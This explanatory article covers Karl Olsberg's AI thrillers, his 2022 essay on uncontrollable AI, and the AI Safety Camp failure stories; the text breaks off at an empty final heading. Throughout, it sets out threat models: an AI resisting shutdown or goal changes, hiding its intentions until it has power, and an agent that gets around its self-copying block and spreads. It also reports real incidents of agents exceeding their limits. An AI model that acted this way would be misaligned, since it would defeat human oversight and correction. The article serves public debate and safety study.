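# Karl Olsberg's Das System (2007) and his later warnings about AI

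## Das System: the author, the plot and the reception in Germany

*Das System* is a German thriller about an artificial intelligence (AI) that emerges on the internet and escapes human control. Aufbau published it in 2007. It was the first novel by Karl Olsberg, an entrepreneur with a doctorate in AI, who has since warned that advanced AI could end human control of the future.

Karl Olsberg is the pen name of Karl von Wendt, who signs his essays, forum posts and interviews as von Wendt. Born in Bielefeld in 1960, he wrote his doctoral thesis on AI and expert systems, according to the Berlin literature festival's biography, ilb's *Karl Olsberg*. Expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, were a large part of what "AI" meant when he finished the doctorate in 1988. He then worked as a management consultant and as a manager at a television station,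 and founded several companies. The business magazine Wirtschaftswoche named one of them "Start-up of the Year 2000", according to AbeBooks' *Karl Olsberg*. He therefore knew the software business first-hand when he made a software entrepreneur the hero of his first book. He has since published more than fifty others, including children's novels set in the world of the computer game Minecraft and several more thrillers about data networks and self-learning programs.

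### The plot

The hero, Mark Helius, finds two employees of his software company dead and is suspected of murder. He concludes that something murderous is happening on the internet. Computers begin to fail around the world, and a hunt begins in which Helius's own life is at stake. According to the publisher's summary on BookBeat's page for *Das System*, either cyber-terrorists are behind the chaos or the network has developed a life of its own. The summary doesn't reveal which is true, how such a thing could arise and spread, or how the hunt ends. Years later, Olsberg described the novel as being about an out-of-control AI, so the terrorists are a false trail.

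The summary begins, "The future of humanity is in danger!" People who study dangers on this scale call them existential risks, meaning risks that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The definition therefore includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. Reinhard Heil, who works in technology assessment, gave some of the usual examples when he interviewed Olsberg for a German journal in 2024 (Heil and von Wendt, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*): nuclear world war, bioterrorism, extreme climate change and global natural disasters.

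Discussions of AI as an existential risk usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as a human in most intellectual domains. The term refers only to a system's ability and implies nothing about how the system would use it. A network that disrupts computers worldwide, as in the novel, would not necessarily be an AGI.

### Sales and reception

*Das System* appeared in 2007 as a 403-page paperback at €9.95, according to Author Wars' *Das System*, a bibliographic record that draws mainly on the German National Library. Hans-Werner Meyer read the audiobook, which came out the same year.

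The book sold well in Germany and went straight onto the bestseller list of the news magazine Der Spiegel, according to *Karl Olsberg*, an author page from Loewe Verlag, which published some of his later books for young readers. Its success abroad is less clear. A biography on the site of the retailer Fishpond calls it an "international bestseller" but gives no foreign sales or editions. Olsberg himself claims only that it was a national bestseller, and he had little reason to understate his sales when introducing himself to English-speaking readers, so "national" is the safer description. His books have appeared in ten languages, according to AbeBooks, but that figure covers all his work and does not show that this novel was translated.

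According to Fishpond's biography, the book was also nominated for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize, a German science fiction award, for best German novel. The other biographies do not mention the nomination, and Fishpond's is also the source of the doubtful word "international", so the claim needs to be confirmed in the prize's own records.

### How realistic was it?

The publisher sold the book as "beklemmend realistisch" (oppressively realistic). Olsberg later disagreed, at least about the AI. In the forum post *VIRTUA* (12 January 2023), he wrote that at the time of his first novel he had "no idea how an AI could really get out of control", and he called the book "highly speculative science fiction". The admission is striking because he has a doctorate in the subject, but he made it while announcing a new novel, Virtua, which he presented as probably his most realistic about AI and which benefited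 from the contrast.

The two judgements are also less opposed than they look. The blurb calls the novel realistic about how quickly a world dependent on technology can collapse, and a novelist can get that right without knowing how an AI would cause it. Olsberg's disclaimer concerns the cause, since he had imagined the failure of control and its consequences but had no explanation of how it could happen.

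In the same post, however, he wrote that reality had since come uncomfortably close to the scenarios in his books. A year later, in the interview with Heil, he defined an uncontrollable AI as one that can get round or counter every measure people take to correct or prevent its decisions. It might do this by being more intelligent than people, or by having spread through technical infrastructure like a virus, so that nobody could remove it. The second scenario is similar to the network that Helius hunts.

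## The 2022 essay: why an AI might become uncontrollable

In 2022, Olsberg published the essay *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, which explains how an AI could escape human control, something *Das System* had not done. He wrote it for scientists in other fields, politicians and other decision-makers outside the AI safety community, particularly in Germany and the European Union. Many of these readers thought of the subject as fiction, and Olsberg quoted the mathematician Irving J. Good, who remarked in 1965 that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

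His argument consists of four hypotheses:

1. Some kinds of AI are uncontrollable.
2. An uncontrollable AI with the wrong goal is an existential risk.
3. It is unclear how people could formulate the goal of such an AI so as to rule out an existential risk with sufficient probability.
4. An uncontrollable AI may be technically possible before 2040.

Olsberg states the last two cautiously. He leaves open whether someone will eventually find a safe goal, and he does not predict that anyone will build an uncontrollable AI by 2040. He thinks the possibility is reason enough to act, because nobody could undo the mistake afterwards.

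In the essay, an AI is uncontrollable if it can defeat nearly all human attempts to correct it, a slightly lower bar than in Olsberg's later interview. He explained his choice of the term "uncontrollable AI" in a companion post, *Let's talk about uncontrollable AI*. Terms such as AGI and "superintelligence" (an AI far more intelligent than any human) are vague, he wrote, and make the problem easy to dismiss as science fiction. They also compare AI with the human mind, so a reader who believes that machines can never be conscious may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In addition, the leading AI companies want to build AGI, whereas hardly any developer would defend building something uncontrollable. However, because nobody sets out to build an uncontrollable AI, the term doesn't help anyone recognise one in advance, and Olsberg admitted in the post that the conditions necessary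 for an AI to be uncontrollable are unknown.

### From a goal to a conflict

Olsberg begins with a planning system that has a goal, which he later defined as a way of ranking possible states of the world. The system uses a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions. It compares the present state with the target state and chooses actions that should reduce the difference. It carries them out by operating machines or influencing people, then measures the results and adjusts the plan. A thermostat has no goal in this sense, because it follows a fixed rule and predicts nothing.

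If the AI's model of the world is detailed enough, it includes the AI itself. The AI can then recognise that it is part of its own plan. Olsberg calls this strategic awareness, a term he took from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He stresses that it is purely analytical and does not imply consciousness. A chess program can calculate, without feeling anything, that losing its queen would lose it the game. In the same way, an AI could calculate that a shutdown would ruin its plan.

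Strategic awareness leads to instrumental goals, which help to achieve almost any other goal. An AI will not achieve its goal if people switch it off or replace that goal with another, so its plan has to prevent both. More power and greater abilities make success more likely whatever the goal is, so Olsberg expects the AI to seek them too.

All this conflicts with people's wish to stay in charge. If people dislike the state the AI is steering towards and try to stop it, the result is what Olsberg calls a "game of dominance", which the AI wins if it reaches its target anyway. The winner can force its decisions on the loser. Olsberg argues that an AI that kept winning would sooner or later control all the important resources on Earth, and that even in the best case people would no longer decide their own future.

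Olsberg argues that an AI could win the game of dominance without being an AGI. Programs beat the best humans at chess and Go but are useless at most other things. He considers dominance a far more complex game, but one that also requires only enough skill to beat the opponents at hand. Speed, memory, access to data and the ability to manipulate people would help, while using tools or moving around in space might matter much less. In his 2024 interview with Heil, he said such an AI might still be unable to fry an egg.

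He also said there that the danger comes mainly from general AIs, which can tackle almost any problem and make long-term plans. A specialised AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would never develop instrumental goals. On his account, an uncontrollable AI could lack many human abilities and so fall short of AGI, but it would need a broad model of the world and the ability to plan, which is much more than skill at one game. The comparison with chess and Go therefore supports the argument only in part. Those games also have fixed rules, and a program can practise them millions of times against itself. The game of dominance has no rules, as Olsberg wrote in 2023, and an AI would have few chances to practise it unnoticed.

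### The computers and the climate

Olsberg illustrates a wrong goal with an example about global warming, which he thinks would work with almost any task. Suppose people ask a strategically aware AI to discover as many new medicines as possible. More computers would speed up the search, so the AI plans to keep building them. The computers need electricity, and generating it warms the planet. The AI may predict the warming perfectly, but its goal doesn't include global temperature, so it ranks 1,001 medicines on a planet too hot for people above 1,000 on a habitable one. It would limit the warming only as far as its computers required. If people tried to close the data centres, they would threaten the goal, so the AI's plan would have to counter them.

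Olsberg argues that adding temperature to the goal is not enough, because somebody has to know which other variables matter. When industrialisation began, people did not know that carbon dioxide was critical, and other critical variables may be just as unknown today. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an AI will often push a variable missing from its goal to an extreme value.

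Olsberg sees a human version of the same failure in the carbon industry. Companies pursue profit without accounting for the planet's temperature, and when governments intervene, the companies lobby or move their factories abroad. Governments sometimes prevail, though, so the comparison supports his point about wrong goals better than his point about uncontrollability.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving an AI goals that properly include what matters to humans. It has already appeared on a small scale. Researchers trained an AI to score points in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, and it steered in an endless circle, collecting bonuses, and never finished the course. The researchers could watch the boat and change the reward, but they would have no second attempt with an uncontrollable AI, because keeping its goal unchanged would be one of its instrumental goals.

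Olsberg thinks even a complete list of variables would not be enough. Training data never match the world exactly, so an AI may learn a goal its developers did not intend, and this may become apparent only after release. Developers often cannot tell why a neural network makes a particular decision, which makes such an error hard to find. Human values also change. For most of history many people found slavery acceptable, and an AI that locked in the values of such a time would have preserved slavery.

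Olsberg considers two remedies. Developers could give the AI a goal that refers to human judgement, roughly an instruction to do whatever a human would find beneficial. He objects that nobody knows how to implement such a vague goal or check that the AI really has it. Alternatively, developers could make the AI ask people to approve its decisions. He grants that an AI that always did so would not be uncontrollable, but it could work only as fast as its supervisors, and they might trust it blindly or be deceived. The delay is a drawback, though the aviation industry accepts slow approval for the sake of safety. Deception is the more serious worry because it would defeat the supervision.

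### Does intelligence lead to dominance?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then head of AI research at Meta, rejected this argument entirely in 2023. He wrote on Twitter that intelligence and dominance are different things. He argued that some humans have a drive to dominate because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans are clever but lack this drive because they are not a social species. He also argued that the cleverest people don't run the world. The news site Futurism quoted his remark that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. He concluded that engineers would design AI to be like such an adviser, very clever and with no wish to take over.

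Olsberg replied the same year that an AI does not need a wish to dominate, because agents with conflicting goals will play the game of dominance whether or not they want to. One reader of his reply compared this to people poisoning ants they find at home, even though they have no instinct for it and most don't enjoy it. Olsberg added that dictators often start out as loyal subordinates, and that the easiest way for an AI to win might be to hide that it was playing. It would make itself useful, people would hand over more and more decisions, and it would turn against them only once its position was secure.

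This answers half of LeCun's objection. A machine can resist correction without any urge to dominate, so the absence of that urge is little reassurance. But LeCun also expected engineers to design AI that stays subservient. Olsberg could reply only that, as far as he understood, nobody knew how, which leaves open whether engineers will learn. His idea of a hidden player also makes the argument hard to test, because a safe AI and a patiently deceptive one would behave equally well. Researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart, for instance from the system's internal workings.

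Olsberg cites goal orthogonality, the principle that an AI's goal is independent of its intelligence, against the more hopeful idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know by itself what is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the principle with a superintelligent AI that turns all accessible matter into paperclips. In a forum discussion with Olsberg, a reader accepted the principle but denied that it justified much alarm. The reader argued that it means a brilliant AI with a terrible goal is possible but does not show how likely developers are to produce one, and that it is compatible with LeCun's view that they can easily avoid doing so.

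The reader is right about the principle. The likelihood of the danger depends on the third hypothesis, which concerns how hard it is to give an AI a good goal and check the result. Olsberg told Heil that the state of the world an AI aimed for would very probably be incompatible with human wishes, and often with human survival. That would be plausible if goals arose at random, since few conceivable goals leave room for people. But developers try to train particular goals into their systems. Experiments are needed to find out how often they fail, and the boat that went in circles is a small piece of evidence that they sometimes do.

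### The Karlsruhe review

Heil, who interviewed Olsberg in 2024, later co-wrote *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a broader criticism of arguments like his. The paper examines the unstated assumptions behind academic work on AI as an existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, read 81 peer-reviewed papers.

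Many of the papers present machines as competitors of humans and treat success in games and tests as a sign of general ability. Many also bring in consciousness or similar mental states, often without evidence that machines could have them. AGI remains so poorly defined that Bareis and colleagues consider it more a mindset than a theory. They also found that calculated probabilities were very common and made speculation seem precise. Almost no paper discusses what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, server farms and politics.

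Olsberg's essay, a forum post, was not in this sample, but the same questions apply to it. It does well on consciousness, which he expressly leaves out. It does worse on competition, since the game of dominance is a contest between humans and a machine, and he relies on victories at board games to make it plausible. He keeps AGI out of the first hypothesis but uses surveys about AGI to support the fourth. He discusses the growth of computing power, but not who would supply an AI with chips and electricity while it was in conflict with its makers. This gap especially weakens the climate example, because if the AI needed thousands of people to build its data centres, they would have many opportunities to stop.

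The review is less convincing as evidence against the risk itself. Bareis and colleagues studied how people argue and did not test whether an AI resists correction. They acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view in the field. They still conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that politicians must treat as a priority. Poor arguments for a danger are a reason to look for better ones, but they do not show that the danger is implausible.

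### Forecasts since 2022

Olsberg took a probability of roughly 25% for AGI before 2040 from expert surveys of the time. He said this was probably a lower limit for the probability of uncontrollable AI, since uncontrollable AI would need fewer abilities than AGI. This does not necessarily follow, because an AI that merely matched humans might still be controllable.

A large expert panel gave a very similar figure in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The panel's definition of AGI was stricter than Olsberg's. A commercial system would have to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful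 tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Other forecasts give much earlier dates. In July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus, a prediction site Olsberg had also cited, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was now speeding up the work. They wrote the update quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

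Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, noted that many sceptics remain, but the recent record supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in geopolitical prediction, had expected too little. The expert panel's own forecast is an example. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. On this evidence 2040 looks like a late date for AGI, and the fourth hypothesis now depends mainly on whether such an AI could escape correction.

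### The agents of 2026

In 2024 Olsberg told Heil that systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. Much of that gap has since closed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Such an agent divides a job into steps, carries them out, checks the results and changes its plan, which is the loop that Olsberg described in 2022. The job still usually comes from a person, and the plan ends when the job does. Completing hours or even days of work does not mean that an agent has acquired a goal it would defend for years.

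Some agents have nevertheless acted in ways their developers did not intend. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of behaviour that ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) described as unexpected or concerning. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one of them involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October. It rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they had happened, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

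The delay matters for Olsberg's thesis because people cannot correct a decision they have not noticed. The cases also confirm that agents with access to real systems can depart from their developers' intentions. They are much weaker evidence that agents pursue instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining power, because an agent may also overstep its limits by misreading an instruction or pursuing a task too persistently. OpenAI was able to investigate and report on these incidents, so they do not amount to uncontrollable AI, which would have to defeat nearly all attempts at correction. It is unknown how common such incidents are, because the reports include only those that the company noticed and chose to publish.

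## Virtua and the failure stories

After *Das System*, Olsberg kept returning to data networks, virtual realities and self-learning programs. The Berlin literature festival's biography names *Rafael 2.0* (2011), *Delete* (2013), *Mirror* (2016) and *Boy in a White Room* (2017) as examples. In 2022 he decided to talk to people working on the danger of AI to learn more about it.

### AI Safety Camp

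AI Safety Camp is an online programme for people who want to try research on AI safety. Participants work in teams, and each team spends about three months on a project under a research lead. The 2023 camp ran from 4 March to 18 June, and some projects required no experience in machine learning, according to the camp's announcement. The programme has also invited project leads for a round from January to April 2026.

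Olsberg first took part in 2022, when he was 61. One of that year's projects, a tabletop role-playing game based on an idea by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, grew into *The Treacherous Turn*. According to *AI Takeover Tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, the players together act as a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, while a game master plays the humans who oppose it. Olsberg worked on the finished game as narrative consultant, according to *The Treacherous Turn is finished*.

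In the *VIRTUA* post of January 2023, Olsberg wrote that since the camp he had come to expect AGI significantly sooner, but he gave no dates. In early 2024 he told Heil that the critical phase might begin before the end of the decade, well before the 2040 date in his essay. The camp probably contributed to this change, since he later wrote that Kokotajlo had "changed the way I look at AI", but it was not the only influence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the interview he pointed to the rush of recent events. He also mentioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had cut his estimate from 20–50 years to 5–20 within a year.

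### The plot of Virtua

Aufbau published *Virtua* in 2023 with the subtitle *KI – Kontrolle ist Illusion* (AI – control is an illusion), according to Author Wars. Olsberg translated the novel into English himself.

The psychologist Daniel gets an unexpected job offer from the Berlin subsidiary of Mental Systems, one of the world's leading technology companies. Mental Systems is racing to build the first AGI, and its AI, Virtua, seems to have put it ahead. The management trusts Virtua, but some people doubt that Virtua deserves its trust. As the pressure grows, the project head gradually cuts back on safety. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the safety team's leader goes missing, and Daniel tries to find out what happened and why.

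In a second strand, Virtua, posing as Juna, talks to a man called Jerry and manipulates his feelings. Around the time Olsberg announced the novel, a forum user called blaked described how a language model had "hacked his mind" in a similar way. Olsberg told a reader that this kind of manipulation had therefore already happened in reality. Blaked's experience is evidence that a chatbot can gain an emotional hold over someone, but not that it would use that hold to carry out a plan, which is the more dangerous part of the novel.

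Olsberg told Heil that *Virtua* is meant mainly to entertain and does not predict the future. He added a long afterword that outlines his view of the real problem, so that readers can separate his opinions from the plot. He still would not call the book educational material, but he hopes it will make people think and lead a few of them to read more about the risks.

### What readers thought

Several readers of the English version discussed it in the comments on the *VIRTUA* post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic. They were already interested in the subject, so their praise is weak evidence of how the novel would affect anyone else. One of them, blf, especially liked the portrayal of the race and how it leads the head of the project to give up safety. Another, mesaoptimizer, enjoyed the many references to ideas from AI safety and would recommend the book to newcomers,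 but thought it was not technical enough for specialists who believed that existing training methods would keep AI safe.

Blf also found a plot hole. Jerry talks to Juna before the company has released her, so she must already have some connection to the outside world. Mesaoptimizer wondered why she doesn't use it to trick an employee into giving her internet access and then copy herself out. Olsberg admitted to blf that he had not thought the contact through, but he had since come up with an explanation and planned to add it to a revised version. The hole matters more here than in an ordinary thriller because developers who want to contain an AI have to know exactly which connections it has.

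A reader called quetzal_rainbow objected that the most reasonable characters call alignment unsolvable, which seemed a poor way to teach people about it. The reader pointed out that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism, calls the problem "incredibly hard" and not impossible. Olsberg replied that his characters don't necessarily speak for him, but that he had painted a dark picture on purpose and doubted that anyone could make an uncontrollable AI provably beneficial, even in theory. He thought it much easier, at least in the short term, to prevent a catastrophe by not building such an AI, and said that developers who claim to know how to make AGI safe should have to prove it.

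His reply offers a way out that does not depend on solving alignment. A reader who knows only the plot and subtitle could easily miss it and conclude that nothing can be done. When another commenter asked for a note saying the situation was less hopeless than the novel implied, Olsberg pointed to the epilogue, where he had given his own view.

### A map of ways to lose control

Olsberg returned to the camp in 2023 to lead a team that wrote failure stories, short and detailed fictional accounts of how AI development could end in catastrophe. Unlike a general argument, a story has to show who makes which mistake, so readers can dispute each step.

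The team began with a map of possible routes, *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues. Some routes start with an AI that acts on its own, and others with what the team called a man-machine system, such as a company whose staff use AI to increase its profits. In what the team called "takeover from within", the staff supply the goals and plans at first but rely on the AI more and more until they are figureheads.

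O'Connell and colleagues suspected that most routes lead to a world controlled by a single misaligned AI. If several AIs could improve themselves, the fastest would pull ahead and have no reason to cooperate with the rest. This assumes that one AI's lead would keep growing. If rivals could copy its methods, or if progress slowed for all of them, several might stay roughly equal.

### Agentic Mess

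Olsberg wrote the first story, *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), with Sofia Bharadia, Peter Drotos, Artem Korotkov and two people who signed with their forum names, mespa and mruwnik. It appeared on 6 June. The story starts with the open-source agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, which gave a language model memory and the ability to act. Volunteers build thousands of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another. One group then releases an agent that can rewrite its own core loop, the sequence of requests it sends to language models. Its goal, which sounds harmless, is to raise its average score on tests such as chess, mathematics and describing pictures.

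The developers include a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug and gets around it with help from an outside language model. Copies are useful because they can share the work and try different strategies. When a developer shuts down the server, test results keep arriving from copies running elsewhere.

People hunt for the copies and delete those they recognise, so the hardest to detect survive and multiply. The copies then compete for computing power, online services collapse, and blackouts and food shortages follow. Because the agents need electricity too, one of the strongest offers to end the crisis, and desperate people do what it asks. It restores order and gains control of most technical infrastructure. Safety experts suspect that it is still only pursuing a better test score.

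AI Safety Camp (2023) wrote that the story shows how even an open-source project short of AGI could become uncontrollable under certain conditions. A story cannot show this, because its authors decide what the agent can do. Von Wendt and colleagues wrote that they had made "unsupported speculations" about how far such self-improvement could go, though they considered the events plausible under their assumptions. Kokotajlo objected that the best AIs would always be in the big companies and that the open-source models of 2023 were not clever enough to start the process. Olsberg agreed that the scenario was not the most likely one. The team had chosen it because few people had described it in detail, and he promised that the next story would be more "mainstream".

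### A Friendly Face

The same six people published that story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), on 20 June. It is set in 2026, when the leading company MegaAI has trained a virtual assistant called Friendlyface. Three other AIs judge each of its decisions during training. One checks whether the decision is legal, another whether it is healthy for the user, and the third whether the user would find it helpful in hindsight. Friendlyface passes every test, and testers feel that it understands them better than they understand themselves.

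The safety team is still worried because training can reward good behaviour but cannot directly reward a good goal. Friendlyface may have learned a different goal and be hiding it until it is too powerful to stop, like the hidden player in Olsberg's reply to LeCun. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. One manager compares it to a teenage daughter who behaves only while her parent is watching.

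With competitors about to launch their own assistants, the managers give the safety team four more weeks. They will cancel the launch if the team can prove that Friendlyface is deceptive, and otherwise release it to test users. This compromise decides the story because it puts the burden of proof on the doubters, when nobody has the tools to provide that proof. The team finds nothing conclusive, and its leader resigns in protest.

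Friendlyface is a huge success and makes MegaAI the most valuable company in history. Rivals mysteriously lose data, and their best staff move to MegaAI. The next leader of the safety team raises the alarm and loses his job the following day over documents that supposedly show him colluding with competitors. The finance chief admits that she just reads the emails Friendlyface writes for her and tells it to send them. A year after the launch, the directors follow "suggestions" that read like orders, and the company is building far more data centres than its services need. The story stops before the AI turns on humanity, but its authors believed it would end with human extinction.

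The plot explains who would supply chips and electricity to an AI in conflict with its makers, which Olsberg's essay did not. MegaAI's managers build the data centres because they are earning a fortune, and by the time anyone wants to stop, the factories are largely automated.

The plot of *A Friendly Face* makes a better case for the loss of control than for the extinction at the end. One reader complained that without knowing the AI's goal, it was impossible to tell whether the outcome was bad, and another saw no reason why people had to die. A co-author answered that a superintelligent AI would probably turn the Earth into a giant computer, whatever its goal, but conceded that the team had not discussed this idea thoroughly enough to put it in the story.

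### MegaAI's 2026 and the real one

The authors did not intend a forecast, but they set their account in 2026, and parts of it can now be compared with actual events that year.

Friendlyface asks the user before it acts, and MegaAI forbids it to run the programs it writes. Many real agents have more freedom and run code, change files and operate browsers directly. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, also gives them persistent memory and a scheduler, so both stories portrayed the open-source pressure accurately.

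MegaAI's finance chief remarks that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed some of its improvements. The parallel with Anthropic is clear, since METR estimates that AI now speeds up development there.

MegaAI buys or drives out most of its competitors within about a year, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and others are still competing. Real agents are also less polished than Friendlyface, which seldom makes errors and usually corrects them itself. Nobody can prove that Friendlyface deceives people or exceeds its limits. The agents in OpenAI's incident reports did exceed their limits, and the company could eventually document how. MegaAI's safety team never had such proof, which would have given it something to correct.

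### From Das System to Virtua

In *Das System*, the AI emerges on the internet, and the publisher's summary mentions nobody who wanted it or earns anything from it. Computers fail around the world, so people soon know something is wrong, and the hero can hunt for the cause. In *Virtua*, a company builds the AI on purpose and expects it to win the most valuable race in the industry. The people best placed to stop it therefore have the strongest reasons to trust it. People gradually lose control of it through safety cuts and manipulation, while the product still seems successful.

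The later mechanism is more convincing because it needs no unexplained awakening, and because companies in other industries are known to cut corners under competition. But it requires an AI that is good at planning and deceiving people, while a program can spread through a network without either skill. Olsberg kept that older idea in *Agentic Mess*, where a program spreads across the internet and causes worldwide breakdowns, much as in his first novel. This time, he and his co-authors explain where the program came from, why it copied itself, and why deleting copies made the remaining ones harder to find.

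## Campaigning in Germany: demands, audience and objections

Olsberg's novels reach people who enjoy thrillers. To reach others, he blogs in German about AI risks at KI-Risiken.de ("KI" is German for "AI") and makes YouTube videos about them, according to his LessWrong profile. He also gives talks and interviews and has designed a simple board game about AI safety. When Heil called him an activist in their 2024 interview, he replied that he saw himself more as an "Aufklärer", someone who informs the public and clears up misconceptions.

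Some of his audiences are small. In 2022 Olsberg told a fellow forum user that he had posted a YouTube video every week for a year and gained 238 followers. He was also due to speak at the adult education centre in Berlin-Spandau, in a series of free discussion evenings called DonnersTALK. According to PulseAugur's *German discussion series to tackle AI existential risks*, an automated summary of a social media announcement, his thesis was that Germany does not take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously enough. The organiser, vhs Spandau (2026), scheduled two evenings for that summer, on 18 June and 16 July, but its programme does not name the speakers, so the date of his talk is uncertain.

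Some people who share his worries would rather he did not address the general public. Shortly before *Virtua* came out, a forum user urged him to aim at scientists instead and warned that the book could make a catastrophe more likely, because publicity about AGI would draw more governments and companies into the race. Olsberg answered that Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would rule the world, so anyone able to build AGI was unlikely to need a novelist to suggest it. He also thought it impossible to warn scientists privately, because journalists read their papers too.

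Olsberg expected two benefits from a public debate. People tend to dismiss a danger they have seen only in films, and serious discussion might change that. It might also change how AI researchers see themselves. They are heroes as long as everyone admires progress in AI, but they might reconsider their work if most people saw powerful AI as a threat to their children. Olsberg wanted safety work to be "cool" and blindly enlarging models to be "uncool". He was trying to change a profession's social standing, which goes well beyond informing people, so Heil's word "activist" was fairly accurate.

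### A moratorium and specialised AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause never happened. Olsberg told Heil that he supports calls for a moratorium because anything that slows the companies' "race across the minefield" helps. He would stop only the further development of general AI. He set no date for resuming it, but said developers should wait at least until they understand such systems better and know how to control them.

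Meanwhile, he would put the effort and investment into specialised AI, which he believes could solve almost all scientific and social problems. AlphaFold is his favourite example because it has helped medical research so much. He admits that people could misuse such a system to develop biological weapons, but sees no danger that it would escape control. He considers general AIs, or "universal geniuses", unnecessary, although they look commercially attractive and are more convenient, since one system can do nearly everything.

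This makes the moratorium easier to defend, because people could still get most of the benefits they hope for from AI. However, AlphaFold is a favourable example, because its developers had a clearly defined problem and a large collection of measured protein structures to train it on, and few social problems offer either. General AI is also convenient, and a company that gave it up would have to build a separate system for each task while its competitors sold one system for all of them. The proposal therefore needs rules that bind every competitor.

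Olsberg also wants more research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI to become uncontrollable, so that people can draw "red lines" that nobody in their right mind would want to cross. He believes that beyond some level of ability, it becomes impossible to predict whether a general AI will be controllable, and nobody knows where that level is. The moratorium is meant to stop development before it gets there. Researchers could still study existing models during the pause, though this might not show how stronger ones would behave.

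In December 2023 the EU agreed that, under its AI Act, companies whose general AI systems pose large systemic risks must evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Olsberg was pleased that Germany had apparently failed to exempt foundation models (large models such as GPT-4), but he doubted the rules would achieve much, because nobody understands why such a model makes one decision and not another. In a later forum post he also asked what an evaluation really tests, since, as he understands it, a user of Claude or ChatGPT talks to a fictional persona, one of a nearly infinite number the underlying model could adopt.

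These objections apply less to the duty to report incidents. A company that notices a system has overstepped its limits can report it before anyone understands why. But it is not certain that a company will notice, since OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of its critical cases.

### Does Germany ignore the danger?

In his 2022 essay *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, Olsberg complained that practically nothing was happening to address the problem, particularly in the EU. Two years later he told Heil that the subject was high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain, but that hardly anyone in Germany took it seriously. Heil objected that technology assessment institutes, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations had studied the possible risks of AI intensively. He agreed that uncontrollable AI received less attention, and Olsberg explained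 that he had meant only grave and existential risks.

Heil's own work soon became a counterexample to the narrower complaint. In 2024 and 2025 he led a project in Karlsruhe, funded by the federal research ministry, on whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity. According to *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the project page of his institute, ITAS, the team planned to analyse the literature and then conduct a Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer questions over several rounds. The team also planned to interview experts to relate the results to Germany. ITAS lists the conversation with Olsberg and *AI going rogue?* among the project's publications.

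So the German state was paying researchers to examine the question that Olsberg said the country ignored, and he can no longer say that nobody there is looking at it. The researchers studied arguments and expert opinion, but did not look for the technical conditions that would define his red lines. Their review concluded that the danger should not be a political priority, and Olsberg can still say that few people in Germany accept his answer.

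Public attention has grown since then. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities, from general release. Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Olsberg wrote in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026) that he had always thought such an institute necessary but not very likely. In October a researcher, an ethicist and a digital expert argued about the risks of AI on Markus Lanz's television talk show, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent*. A television debate reaches far more people than an evening in Spandau. However, neither the debate nor Plattner's call commits the government to anything.

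### Do the warnings help the AI companies?

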